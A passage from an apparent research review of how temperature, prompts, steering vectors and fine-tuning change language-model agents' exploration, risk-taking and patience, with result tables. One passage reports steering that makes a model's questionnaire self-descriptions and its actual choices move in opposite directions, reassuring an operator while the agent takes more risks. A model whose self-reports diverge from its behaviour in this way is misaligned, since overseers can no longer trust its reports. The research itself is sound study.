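| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.11 → 1.67 | 11.0 → 15.7 | 3,686 → 1,504 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.22 → 2.55 | 10.9 → 16.6 | 3,089 → 1,678 |
| o3-mini | 1.20 → 2.56 | 11.9 → 14.1 | 3,064 → 1,804 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.36 → 1.10 | 19.7 → 15.7 | 2,551 → 1,551 |
| People | 1.08 | 11.3 | 1,509 |

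Reasoning raised φ in all five models, but more exploration was not always better. In the ten-round task, three of the five had higher regret with reasoning, probably because they had too few rounds left to use what they learned. In the longer task, where the best arm can change over time, reasoning cut regret by 31% to 59%.

The fitted φ is only a rough guide to what an agent is doing. Zhang and colleagues also fitted the formula to the ε-greedy rule, which ignores uncertainty, and φ rose from −4.5 to 27 as they raised the rule's share of random choices from 10% to 90%. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm chooses the arm with the highest estimate plus a bonus for uncertainty, but its fitted φ was about −10 in the four-armed task. All the language models also had a negative φ in that task. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models failed to direct their exploration there, but a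 negative φ can't establish this, because UCB directs its exploration and had one too.

### Why token temperature is not action temperature

The maze agent's temperature applies to the scores of actions, but a language model's applies to the scores of tokens, and an action usually takes several tokens. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) gives the example of a command to open a wooden door. Changing its last token from "door" to "box" sends the game in another direction. "Get lamp" and "take lamp" also differ by only one token, but they are the same action.

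Suppose a model gives "get lamp" a probability of 50%, "take lamp" 45% and "open door" 5%. If each command were a single token, a temperature of 2 would change these to 44%, 42% and 14%. The agent's wording would vary between "get" and "take", but it would still go for the lamp 86% of the time.

Random sampling is also more likely to spoil longer commands. If a higher temperature gives each token a 3% chance of being wrong, a ten-token command has a 26% chance of containing an error. The result may be a new action, but it is more likely to be a command the game cannot parse.

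### Two results that seem to disagree

Zhang and colleagues compared low, default and high temperatures in models without built-in reasoning, keeping the prompts the same. The fitted values of β, φ and ρ varied slightly, with no systematic pattern. They concluded that temperature does not explain the gains from reasoning.

Gurjar and colleagues got a very different result in the five-button task with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. They averaged the results of 20 runs for each language model setting. DORA is their own method, and the last row shows what pressing buttons at random would give.

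| Method | Regret after 200 rounds | Regret after 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 36.0 | 90.0 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 36.0 | 90.0 |
| Temperature 1 | 38.4 | 86.9 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 28.5 | 34.6 |
| Temperature falling from 2 to 0 | 21.7 | 37.2 |
| DORA | 15.3 | 28.7 |
| UCB | 13.7 | 17.6 |
| Random presses | 32 | 80 |

At temperature 0, the model did worse than chance. It pressed the best button 10% of the time and had a suffix failure in 90% of runs. This would happen if it stuck with the best button in two of the 20 runs and with a wrong one in the other 18. At temperature 1.5, it had no suffix failures in the 500-round test.

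The range of temperatures tested could explain the disagreement. Almost all of the change in Llama came at temperatures above 1, which makes sense if the model strongly favours one button. Suppose that button's token score is 9 higher than each of the other four. At a temperature of 1, the model presses another button about once in 2,000 rounds, so most runs never try one. At 1.5, it does so about five times in 500 rounds. If one of those presses is lucky, the result enters the history in the prompt and can change which button the model favours. If the high setting used by Zhang and colleagues was close to 1, both results could be right.

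The choice of model matters too. Gurjar and colleagues also tried lowering the temperature over the course of the task on Qwen 2.5 7B, in the same task with 200 rounds. This had cut Llama's regret from 36.0 to 21.7, but Qwen's stayed at 36.0. That would happen if Qwen preferred its favourite button more strongly than Llama did. If the favourite leads the other buttons by 15 logits, even a temperature of 2 makes the model press another button only about once in 450 rounds.

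The difference in measures is a less likely explanation, because an agent that goes from almost never finding the best button to finding it in every run has changed its choices enough that the fitted values should change too. The difference in tasks may matter more, since an agent with two arms and ten rounds has less opportunity to get stuck. The temperature range and the model are therefore the best explanations, but nobody has yet tested them by running the same models at temperatures from 0 to 2 and reporting both regret and fitted exploration.

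A high temperature that helps in one task may not help in another. In TextWorld, a cooking game in which the agent types commands, Llama scored 39% of the available points at temperature 0, 14% at temperature 1 and nothing at 1.5, the setting that had helped it in the bandit task. There are many more ways to fail in the game than in the bandit task, where the model only has to write one short sentence with a colour in it.

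### Sampling whole actions

DORA, short for Diversity-Oriented Ranking of Actions, moves the randomness from tokens to complete actions. In text games, each step works as follows:

1. The model decides whether to act greedily, taking its most likely action, or to explore.
2. If it explores, it lists 20 possible actions in a single answer. Asking for a list produces more variety than asking the same question 20 times.
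3. The program removes any action the agent has already tried at the same observation.
4. The program scores the remaining actions using the probabilities of their tokens.
5. The model picks a number λ, and the program draws an action with probability proportional to exp(λ × score).

The score has two parts. For each action, the program takes the logarithm of every token's probability, then computes the mean and the variance. A high mean shows that the model finds the action plausible. A high variance shows that some of its tokens fit much worse than others, which is often a sign of a garbled command. The program rescales both parts to run from 0 to 1 across the list and combines them:

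score = 0.8 × mean − 0.2 × variance

If three candidates have rescaled means of 1, 0.5 and 0 and rescaled variances of 0, 0.5 and 1, their scores are 0.8, 0.3 and −0.2. At λ = 0, the agent picks each a third of the time. At λ = 2.5, the probabilities are 73%, 21% and 6%, and at λ = 10, the agent picks the first more than 99% of the time. So λ is an inverse temperature, like Doya's β, but it applies to complete actions.

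The rescaling gives λ a similar effect everywhere. Scores can differ by at most 1, so at λ = 2.5 no candidate is more than about 12 times as likely as another. A token temperature has no such limit, since its effect depends on how confident the model is. But rescaling also hides real differences in confidence. Even if 20 candidates are almost equally plausible, the program stretches their means to fill the whole range.

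In the bandit task, a schedule raises λ exponentially to 40 by the end of the run. λ is still only about 3 at the halfway point, so the agent explores for much of the run and then settles quickly. After 500 rounds, DORA's regret was 28.7, only modestly better than the 34.6 achieved with a temperature of 1.5. Raising the temperature alone produced about 90% of DORA's improvement over temperature 0. DORA's advantage was much larger after 200 rounds, when its regret was 15.3 against 28.5.

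DORA is more useful in the text games. In TextWorld, it raised Llama's score from 41% to 50% and Qwen's from 29% to 45%, compared with a plain prompt. Llama also repeated itself less with DORA. It fell into 185 loops and escaped from 36, compared with 612 loops and 3 escapes with the plain prompt. In a related game called TextWorldExpress, however, Llama scored 60% with a standard prompt that alternates reasoning and acting, and 53% with DORA.

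Two further tests help to explain these gains. When Gurjar and colleagues let Qwen choose at random from the same kind of candidate list, its TextWorld score fell to 15%, about half its score without exploration. The agent needed plausible new actions, since variety alone made it worse. The researchers also replaced each model's own decisions about when to explore with the fixed schedule from the bandit task. In one run per model, Llama's score fell from 42% to 21% and Qwen's from 43% to 6%.

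This second test suggests that a simple exploration dial would work poorly. A setting that rises or falls over the whole episode makes the agent explore when it already knows what to do, and may already favor exploitation when the agent gets stuck. Llama chose to explore in only 4% of its TextWorld steps, but still gained about nine points.

### Random beliefs instead of random actions

In Thompson sampling, an older way to explore, the agent randomizes its beliefs and then chooses the action that looks best under them. In the five-button task, it draws one plausible payment rate for each button and presses the button with the highest. If a button has paid 3 times in 4 presses, the plausible rates have a standard deviation of about 0.18, which falls to about 0.07 after 30 payments in 40 presses. Little-used buttons are therefore more likely to get a very high draw, and the agent explores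 less as it learns more.

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, divided this work among three copies of GPT-4o. The first summarized the agent's information and its uncertainty, the second used the summary to draw a hypothesis about the payment rates, and the third chose the best button under that hypothesis. They then varied the temperature of only the second copy.

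At temperatures up to 1, many runs looked greedy because the hypothesis usually favoured whichever button had produced a reward most often so far. At 1.2, the agent had lower regret over 100 rounds than ordinary Thompson sampling. Llama showed the same kind of threshold, so the temperature range is now a more convincing explanation for the disagreement above. The result also shows that a useful temperature depends on what the model is writing, because a slightly odd hypothesis can still lead to a valid button press, while a slightly odd command may do nothing.

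In *Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model predicts the reward of every arm, and a program picks the arm with the highest prediction. The program starts with a high temperature, which makes the early predictions noisy, and lowers it over time. This method beat asking the model to choose an arm directly, and a falling temperature worked better than a fixed one. The program has to lower the temperature because the noise in the model's predictions doesn't necessarily shrink as evidence accumulates, whereas in true Thompson sampling it does.

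Sun and colleagues also built a version that sets the temperature to 0 and explores using a formula that gives every arm some chance of being chosen but favours those with better predicted rewards. This version also did better than direct choice. An engineer can therefore adjust exploration without making the language model's output more random.

### A vector for moving on

Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare tried to control exploration by changing the model's activations in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (2024). They found that agents drew strong conclusions from little evidence, and that changing how the model sampled tokens was not enough to fix this. They built a steering vector by averaging the model's activations, giving more weight to moments when its choice of action was uncertain. With the vector added, the agent varied its actions more and expressed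 more uncertainty about its decisions. Random exploration alone could make actions more varied, so this does not show that the vector made the agent seek out what it knew least about.

A more recent experiment found a larger effect, and measured it more finely, in a different kind of search. In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) asked five small models to name as many animals as they could. Like people, the models tend to name animals in clusters, such as farm animals and then sea animals. Leckie and colleagues counted a switch whenever an animal shared no category with the one before it.

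They recorded activations just before each animal and fitted a classifier to predict whether the model was about to switch. For Gemma 2 9B, the classifier at layer 26 gave a coming switch a higher score than a coming non-switch 72% of the time. They turned the classifier's weights into a steering vector and scaled it to half the average length of the activations at that layer. Adding this vector raised the share of animals that were switches from 0.29 to 0.70, and subtracting it lowered the share to 0.07.

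At the most effective layers, Leckie and colleagues' vector changed switching significantly more than random vectors of the same length in every model. But its effect varied by layer, and subtracting it was less reliable than adding it, especially in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering also reduced the quality of the output. The prompt asked for different animals, but one steered list names horse, dog, cat, cow, pig, goat and chicken, then keeps repeating the same farm animals, with four cows among its first 21 entries. An agent that repeats itself this way has a low switch rate partly because it is failing the task.

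Switching from farm animals to sea animals resembles foraging. The models became more likely to switch as they ran out of strongly activated animals in the current category, much as the Hamburg volunteers left an apple tree when its harvests shrank. But switching differs from exploration in a bandit task, where an agent tries options to find out something it does not know. The model already knows the animals, and a good switch earns no hidden reward and reveals nothing new about the world.

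One signal, the vector, can therefore change how readily a model moves on, which is a plausible part of exploration. But this does not show that the model would try an untested button. An obvious test is to add the same vector to an agent in a bandit task and check whether it chooses the arms it knows least about. If it only switches more often, its regret could rise. Leckie and colleagues leave open whether the effect extends to other kinds of search.

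### The names of the options

The wording of a task can also counteract any setting for exploration. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave models three arms with fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and changed only the arms' names. Some names were random strings such as "f4tjo5". Others were "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", either on the correct arms or with "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped. The table shows regret in a clothing-recommendation version of the task, from 0 for always choosing the best arm to 1 for always choosing the worst.

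| Model | Random strings | Correct ranks | Swapped ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

UCB, which doesn't use the arms' names, scored 0.15. When the names were random strings, Qwen explored about as well as UCB. When the names were ranks, Qwen mostly relied on them and stopped exploring, so its results were excellent if the ranks were right and terrible if they were wrong. OLMo chose the worst arm every time when the ranks were swapped. Trying each arm once would have been enough to identify the best one, because the payments never varied.

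These labels affected Gemini less, but other labels still had a large effect. When the names were items of clothing and the prompt described the user's tastes and climate, Gemini's regret was 0.07 with the names on the correct arms and 0.56 with them swapped. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, so small differences mean little, but the largest ones are unlikely to be due to chance.

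A written instruction is the simplest way to make a model explore more. When Austin and colleagues warned the models that names could mislead and told them to explore, the models tried more arms. This usually lowered regret when the names were misleading and raised it when they were helpful, so the instruction did not make the models better at judging when to explore. In TextWorld, a prompt encouraging exploration raised Llama's score by about two points over the plain prompt and lowered Qwen's by six.

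The rewards also influenced exploration. Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 from every reward, so that the arms gave −25, −50 and −75. The best arm still led by the same margin, but the models explored much more, as if any negative reward meant that something better must be available. An engineer who set an exploration control using positive rewards would have to reset it for an agent that receives the same outcomes expressed as losses.

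## Can a signal added inside a language model change how much risk it takes?

Several research groups have made open language models gamble more or less by adding a vector to their activations. The vectors that change choices most reliably are derived from the model's own choices, but they often have little effect outside the task used to derive them.

Suppose someone can have $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000. The gamble is worth 0.8 × 4,000 = $3,200 on average, so a risk-neutral person takes it, but a risk-averse person may prefer the sure money. Under Doya's value function, f = r/(r + Q), where r is the reward, the preference switches from the sure money to the gamble as Q rises past 12,000. Below that point, the extra $1,000 adds too little value to make up for the chance of getting nothing.

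A model could also turn down the gamble for reasons unrelated to preference. It might miscalculate 80% of 4,000 as 2,800, or treat the payout as less certain than the prompt states. A steering vector could change the model's preference, its perception of risk or its arithmetic, and any of these changes could produce the same choice. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separates perception from choice by having the model both rate a market's risk from 0 to 100 and divide money among assets of low, medium and high volatility.

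### A vector from 3,000 choices

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, built their vector from choices by Gemma 2 9B. Every gamble paid $0, $50 or $100, and only the probabilities varied. The model made 3,000 choices between two gambles, and after each choice a new random gamble replaced the rejected one. The prompt showed only the current pair, in random order.

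The sequence forms a Markov chain, because each step depends only on the gamble that survived the last one. Zhu and colleagues assume that the model picks a new gamble z′ over the current gamble z with probability

π(z′) / [π(z) + π(z′)]

where π measures how much the model favours each gamble. Take a chain with only two gambles, X and Y, in which the model picks X three times out of four. The chain leaves X on a quarter of steps and leaves Y on three quarters, so in the long run it spends three times as long at X. The time spent at each gamble therefore reveals π. Zhu and colleagues smoothed the surviving gambles into a density over all possible gambles.

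Zhu and colleagues then asked the model to say in one word how much each gamble appealed to it, and recorded its activations. They fitted a regression to predict each gamble's density from those activations, and used its coefficients as the steering vector. In the toy model with a two-number residual stream, the vector would be (3, 1) if the predicted density rose by 3 for each unit of the first number and by 1 for each unit of the second. They scaled the real vector to length 1.

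The density reflects how attractive a gamble is, which depends on its average payout as well as its risk. For example, anyone would prefer a 90% chance of $100 to a 10% chance. Comparing a sure $50 with an even chance of $0 or $100 would isolate risk, since both average $50. But the regression used gambles with different average payouts, so the vector might only make gambles more appealing, which is not quite the same as making the model more tolerant of risk.

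### Four gambles and 150 everyday risks

The choice test used only four gambles: an 80% chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000, a 5% chance of $100 against a sure $5, and the same pairs with losses in place of gains. Zhu and colleagues measured how much the probability of choosing the gamble differed between positive and negative steering. They also tested two other vectors. One was the difference between activations for words such as "danger" and "gamble" and activations for words such as "safety" and "guarantee". The other came from the same regression as before, but used certainty equivalents, measured here as the model's stated maximum price for playing each gamble.

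Both vectors built from the model's behaviour shifted its choices in the intended direction. The vector built from word lists had little effect, possibly in part because the lists grouped "loss" with risk and "gain" with safety, although a gamble can bring either.

Zhu and colleagues next asked the model to rate 150 real-world risks from 1 to 7, including bungee jumping, betting on horses and trusting a stranger with personal information. With positive steering, the Markov chain vector changed ratings far more than the word-list vector (t = 88.95) but only slightly more than the certainty-equivalent vector (t = 2.41). Dividing these t values by the square root of 150 gives differences of about 7.3 and 0.2 standard deviations. With negative steering, the Markov chain vector again had the largest effect, but the word-list vector came second. The Markov chain vector's lead was 0.9 standard deviations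 over the word-list vector and 1.3 over the certainty-equivalent vector.

The evidence from free text is weaker, because Zhu and colleagues judged it by word clouds and examples. With positive steering, the model often used milder language to complete sentences such as "I think cheating on an exam". It called stealing a cable connection "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts, but it still called cheating "a very bad idea".

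This method may produce more than one control signal, because each layer had its own regression and therefore its own vector. The chain's vector worked best at layer 39 for choices and layer 8 for ratings, and the text test used the final layer. Zhu and colleagues compare the order, with ratings before choices, to human psychology, in which perception comes before decision. If they are right, the early vector changes how dangerous something seems and the late one changes what the model chooses, so they are two different signals made by the same method.

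The early vector may not capture a stable preference. If the Markov chain and the certainty equivalents measured the same preference, their vectors should point in similar directions. The correlation between the vectors was 0.64 at layer 41, but 0.04 at layer 10 and −0.63 at layer 1. A stricter test of a single control signal would choose a layer and strength using gambles, then keep both fixed for the ratings.

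The choice result also needs a larger test. Zhu and colleagues chose the best of about 40 layers using the same four gambles, which tends to make the effect look stronger than it is. Their strongest settings, in either direction, added a vector of length 900 at every token. Their example prompt makes the gamble option A, and adding such a large vector so near the output might favour the letter A whatever it stood for. Swapping the letters and trying random vectors of the same length would check this.

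In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, none of the three vectors noticeably changed the model's choices, because it always picked the gamble. They still changed its risk ratings, so a model can describe the world as safer or more dangerous without changing what it does.

### Saying and doing

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) studied this gap in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They tested nine ways of building a risk vector on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models did two tasks, deciding how many cards to turn over in one and how many times to pump a balloon in the other. Each extra card or pump could earn more but risked a loss. The models also answered two questionnaires, one about personality and one about risky activities.

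The table gives the median effect of each kind of vector, in standard deviations of the effects of random vectors. Kocielnik and colleagues counted only effects above 3.5.

| Source of the vector | Effect on choices | Effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the task | 6.2 | 33.4 (risk), 6.9 (personality) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
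| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

A vector made by describing a bold person to the model makes it describe itself as bold but doesn't change how much it gambles. None of the 40 tests of such vectors on the model's choices passed the threshold, and increasing the vectors' strength didn't help. Vectors made from the model's own choices passed all 16 of their tests, but they kept only 7% of their effect when moved between the card and balloon tasks.

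Task instructions seem to affect both what the model says and what it does, but much of their effect on choices came from a shortcut. For example, "Flip as many cards as possible" is an instruction to pick a large number as well as to take risks. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the parts of the task-instruction vector that aligned with such shortcuts, it kept 32% of its effect on choices, compared with 74% for vectors derived from the model's own choices.

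They also combined a vector that changed choices with one that changed questionnaire answers. When they reversed the questionnaire vector, choices and answers moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. An operator who turns up caution and then asks the agent whether it is cautious could therefore be reassured while the agent takes more risks.

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, also found that a vector derived from the model's own behaviour works better. Their slot machine paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so a $10 bet lost $1 on average. They compared the model's activations when it bet boldly and when it bet cautiously, adjusting for its balance and the round number. Adding the difference to the activations raised the share of its balance that the model bet. Removing that direction lowered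 the share by 3.7 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 5.2 in Llama 3.1 8B.

The effect was larger than that of random vectors of the same size, and the strongest dose was only 9% of the typical length of the activations in each of six layers. When Lee and colleagues added a different direction, one that predicted how aggressively the model would bet, the bets did not change. Zhu and colleagues also used regression to find what predicts preference, so accurate prediction alone would not have shown that their vector could steer the model.

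Lee and colleagues took vectors derived from one gambling game and tested them on Gemma in other games. Seven of ten combinations moved behaviour as predicted, one short of the pass mark they had set in advance. The three failures all involved a wheel game in which the model already played on 82% of rounds, leaving little room for an increase. Seven in ten is more encouraging than the 7% that Kocielnik and colleagues found, but the two numbers measure different things, because an effect can go in the predicted direction in a new task and still be small.

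Every bet loses money on average, so a model that bets more could have a greater appetite for risk or a worse grasp of the odds, and the vector does not distinguish between the two. The rules of the game can also have a large effect. When Lee and colleagues let Llama change its stake every round, it went bankrupt in 82% of games, compared with 6% when the stake was fixed. An engineer who wants to reduce bankruptcies might start by limiting what agents can bet.

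Less is known about agents that use tools. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), a vector meant to change how much risk a Qwen agent takes mainly made it act more independently, as did the vectors for four other traits.

### A dial for buying and selling

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, steered investment decisions by adding a number to one neuron. They gave five open models equal amounts of good and bad news about each of 427 companies and asked whether to buy or sell. Qwen3 8B chose to buy about 79% of the time. Setting the added number to −11.44 brought this close to half and changed 30% of its decisions. In every model, moving the number in one direction steadily increased buying, but two models needed the opposite direction from the other three. Scores on seven benchmarks changed by at most 1.6 percentage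 points.

The dial also affected how Qwen did research. Park and colleagues had it search company earnings calls before making a decision. At the neutral setting for this task, its search queries emphasized bad news 88% more than without steering, and the passages it chose to open emphasized bad news 41% more. This neutral setting was −34.42, three times as far from zero as before. If an operator had kept the first setting, the agent would still have leaned towards buying.

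Buying and selling both carried risk, and the model had no safe option. The signal therefore seems to control how optimistic the model is about a company, which is closer to its perception of risk than to its preference for risk. Other work steers an emotion instead. For example, *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) steers fear in gambles that mix gains and losses.

### Prompts and training as alternatives

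In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B to choose between a risky stock-market fund and safer US Treasuries. They took their steering vector from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the model's activations into many features, most of them zero at any moment. Increasing the feature they chose, labelled "avoidance and caution in various contexts", moved the model smoothly towards Treasuries. Prompting it to be 10%, 20% or 30% more risk-averse instead made its preference jump, and the jumps persisted with GPT-5.5 and finer steps.

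The steered and prompted models also chose between two projects with identical risk, one worth $12 million and the other $7 million, so risk aversion gave no reason to choose the smaller. The steered model chose the $12 million project at every strength tested, but the prompted model switched to the $7 million project as the instruction grew stronger. This is good evidence that the vector was more specific than the prompt, though it comes from very few questions.

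Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, offered Llama 3.3 70B a sure 50 tokens or an even chance of n tokens, where tokens are the game's currency. A risk-neutral agent switches to the gamble at n = 100. These are the points at which the model switched:

| Condition | Switches at about |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 125 |
| Prompt: "barely risky" | 125 |
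| Prompt: "slightly risky" | 20–25 |
| Moderate steering | 75 |
| Stronger steering | 65–70 |
| Reasoning step by step | 140 |

When prompted to be "slightly risky", the model chose the gamble even at n = 25, where a win pays half as much as the sure option. It was apparently just picking whichever answer looked risky, so the prompt didn't produce a useful preference for risk. With steering, the model took gambles that were worse on average but could pay more than the sure option. Example answers in the prompt were no better at controlling how much risk the model took. The switching point stayed between 97 and 101 whether none or all of the examples chose the gamble.

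Prompts can also weaken as the context grows. Park and colleagues matched their dial to an instruction to be pessimistic about stocks, then lengthened the context from about 550 tokens to 16,025. The instruction gradually lost its effect, but the dial did not. Prompts do reliably change questionnaire scores. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), "cautious" prompts produced risk-tolerance scores in the low 20s and "aggressive" prompts produced scores of 30 to 45. But Kocielnik and colleagues' results are a reason not to treat such scores as evidence about choices.

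Fine-tuning can have a larger effect than steering. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3 8B to be risk-averse with small gambles and tested it with astronomically large ones. The model originally chose the safe option 2% of the time, which rose to about 70% with supervised fine-tuning, 52% with training on preferred and rejected answers, and 39% with activation steering. In an abstract for the workshop version, they instead describe steering as poor on Qwen and Gemma and better on Llama, so the 39% may depend on the set-up.

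Ordinary fine-tuning gives a model one fixed attitude to risk, and changing it means training again. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single model to take the risk level as an input, like the robot policy that could plan for only its worst outcomes. Training can also have side effects. In one comparison in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), training raised a model's score for risk-averse answers from 0.53 to 0.95, but also raised its score for short-sighted answers from 0.33 to 0.70.

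The size of the stakes can change a model's attitude to risk, whichever method sets it. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that at the lowest stakes, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of a gamble's average value to avoid the risk, and at $10 million they would give up about 15%. Two smaller open models stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes. An operator who calibrates an agent with small sums should therefore test it again before trusting it with large ones.

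## Can a signal added inside a language model make it more patient?

Adding a vector to a language model's activations can change whether it favours a small sum now or a larger one later. Two studies from 2026 tried this on Qwen3 models, and one found very large effects. It is less clear that either vector controls patience itself, because it may also make answers more strategic or less urgent. Neither study tested whether steering helps an agent stick with a long task.

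### How steeply people and models discount

A choice between rewards that arrive at different times is called an intertemporal choice. Doya's discount factor shrinks a reward by the same fraction for every step of delay. Psychologists usually describe people with a hyperbola instead:

V = A/(1 + kD)

Here A is the amount, D is the delay in days, V is what the delayed amount is worth now, and k sets how steeply that value falls with delay. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) uses k = 0.013 as its human benchmark. At that rate, $100 in a year is worth 100/(1 + 0.013 × 365), or about $17, now. At k = 0.005 it is worth about $35, so a lower k means more patience.

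With hyperbolic discounting, a person's preference can also reverse when both payments are delayed equally. At k = 0.013, $100 in 100 days is worth about $43 today, so the person prefers $50 now. If both payments move a year further away, the $50 is worth about $9 and the $100 about $14, so the person prefers to wait for the $100. A constant discount factor never produces this reversal. *Why wait?* (2026) notes that economists tend to assume a constant rate and that reinforcement learning researchers mostly choose one for computational convenience, although real decisions to wait depend on context.

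Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave several models a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. Qwen3-4B's answers corresponded to a discount rate (k) of 0.0025, and those of Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini to 0.0016. By this measure, the models are several times more patient than people.

In a closer test, the researchers raised or lowered the later sum in each question until the model switched its choice. Qwen3-4B's median k at the switching point was 0.018, which is higher than the questionnaire's estimate and makes the model less patient than the human benchmark. When the model wrote a short explanation before answering, the search found a switching point for only 10 of the 27 questions. In one case the model turned down $620 in a week for $31 today, which implies a k of at least 2.7, about a thousand times the questionnaire's estimate.

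Similarly, *Sparks of Rationality* reports that in most of the models it tested, willingness to wait did not vary with delay and reward as discounting predicts. Steering towards sadness did not consistently fix this. It is also unclear whose preference a model expresses. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a chatbot explained its answer as an estimate of where a typical human would switch. Such explanations can be wrong, but if this one is right, a vector might change the model's estimate of human impatience rather than any preference of its own.

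### From planning questions to money

Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built their vector from 400 questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer. For example, a project roadmap could cover what the team can deliver in 30 days or what position it wants in 10 years. The vector was Qwen3-32B's mean activation for the long-term answers minus that for the short-term ones, scaled to length 1. They added it at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model generated.

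On 100 new questions of the same kind, the unsteered model chose the long-term answer 77% of the time. Steering at layer 44 with a strength of 128 raised this to 93%, and a strength of −128 lowered it to 34%. Random vectors of the same length changed the rate by at most 5.6 percentage points. These interventions are strong, since a vector of length 128 is 36% to 63% as long as the activations it changes, depending on the layer.

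Mráz and Shenk then asked the model whether a user should take one sum now or another after a delay. None of the training questions had this form. They summarised the answers with an indifference multiplier, the ratio of the later sum to the immediate one at which the model switches to recommending the later sum. A multiplier of 3 means $300 later is as good as $100 now. If the model followed the hyperbola exactly, the multiplier would be 1 + kD.

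Because models don't always switch cleanly, Mráz and Shenk calculated the multiplier m from all the answers at a given delay. They tested ratios of 1, 1.01, 1.1, 1.5, 2, 5, 10 and 100. If q is the share of answers that favour taking the money now at each ratio, and w is the width of the interval around that ratio on a logarithmic scale, then

log m = Σ wq

If the model takes the money now at every ratio up to 2 and waits at every ratio from 5 up, m is √(2 × 5), or about 3.2. If it always takes the money now, m is 100, the highest possible value. The table shows the results at layer 40, averaged over 12 delays from an hour to ten years.

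| Steering strength | Mean indifference multiplier | Answers that favour waiting |
|---|---|---|
| −128 | 8.34 | 36% |
| 0 | 2.67 | 55% |
| 128 | 1.12 | 80% |

The later sum that matched $100 now was $834 when Mráz and Shenk steered the model towards the present, $267 without steering, and $112 when they steered it towards the future. At a delay of ten years, the matching sum was more than 56 times as large with steering towards the present as with steering towards the future. The true gap may be larger, because the model steered towards the present still took the money now when the alternative was 100 times as much, turning down a return of about 58% a year. The same model accepted less than 6% a year when steered towards the future.

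Most of the change came at long delays, as expected if the vector changes something like k. Even at k = 0.013, a payment delayed by an hour needs to be only 0.05% larger than an immediate one to be equally attractive, while a payment delayed by ten years needs to be 48 times as large. A vector that only made the model favour the word "later" would probably have had a similar effect at every delay.

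Random vectors did not reproduce the result. Across the seven layers tested, the multiplier was 4.55 to 14.46 times as large with negative steering as with positive steering. With random vectors, this ratio ranged from 0.39 to 1.69, so the sign of the steering strength did not predict whether the multiplier would rise or fall.

However, the best layer depended on the test. The next table compares the gap between positive and negative steering on the planning questions with the ratio of the two money multipliers. The money results come from a repeat in which the model sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.8.

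| Layer | Gap on planning questions (percentage points) | Ratio of money multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 23.9 | 5.2 |
| 28 | 25.3 | 7.5 |
| 32 | 37.6 | 13.8 |
| 36 | 37.5 | 10.8 |
| 40 | 28.0 | 6.6 |
| 44 | 59.4 | 4.3 |
| 48 | 25.7 | 7.2 |

Layer 44 had the largest effect on planning questions and the smallest on money questions. An engineer who used the planning questions to choose a layer would have chosen the one with the weakest control over financial advice. Zhu and colleagues' risk vector also worked best at different layers for choices than for ratings.

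### Better plans, up to a point

Mráz and Shenk also steered the model on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which models plan complete itineraries within a budget and other constraints. They used 180 requests and measured the share of commonsense checks that the plans passed. Moderate steering towards the future raised this share, and steering towards the present lowered it. But steering towards the future at a strength of 128 also lowered it, probably because the text was becoming less coherent.

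The setting that brought the money multiplier down to 1.12 therefore also made the model a worse planner. To keep the model competent, an operator would have to use a weaker setting and accept a smaller change in its advice. The improvement at moderate strengths is hard to interpret because Mráz and Shenk do not know which checks the steered plans began to pass. The improvement could have come from a longer time horizon or from a more systematic writing style.

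They did not compare the vector with a prompt, which might also work well. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) made that comparison on an older model, Llama 2 13B Chat. The table shows the average probability that model gave to the impatient answer on 50 questions.

| Instruction | Vector towards patience | No vector | Vector towards impatience |
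|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Be patient | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Be impatient | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

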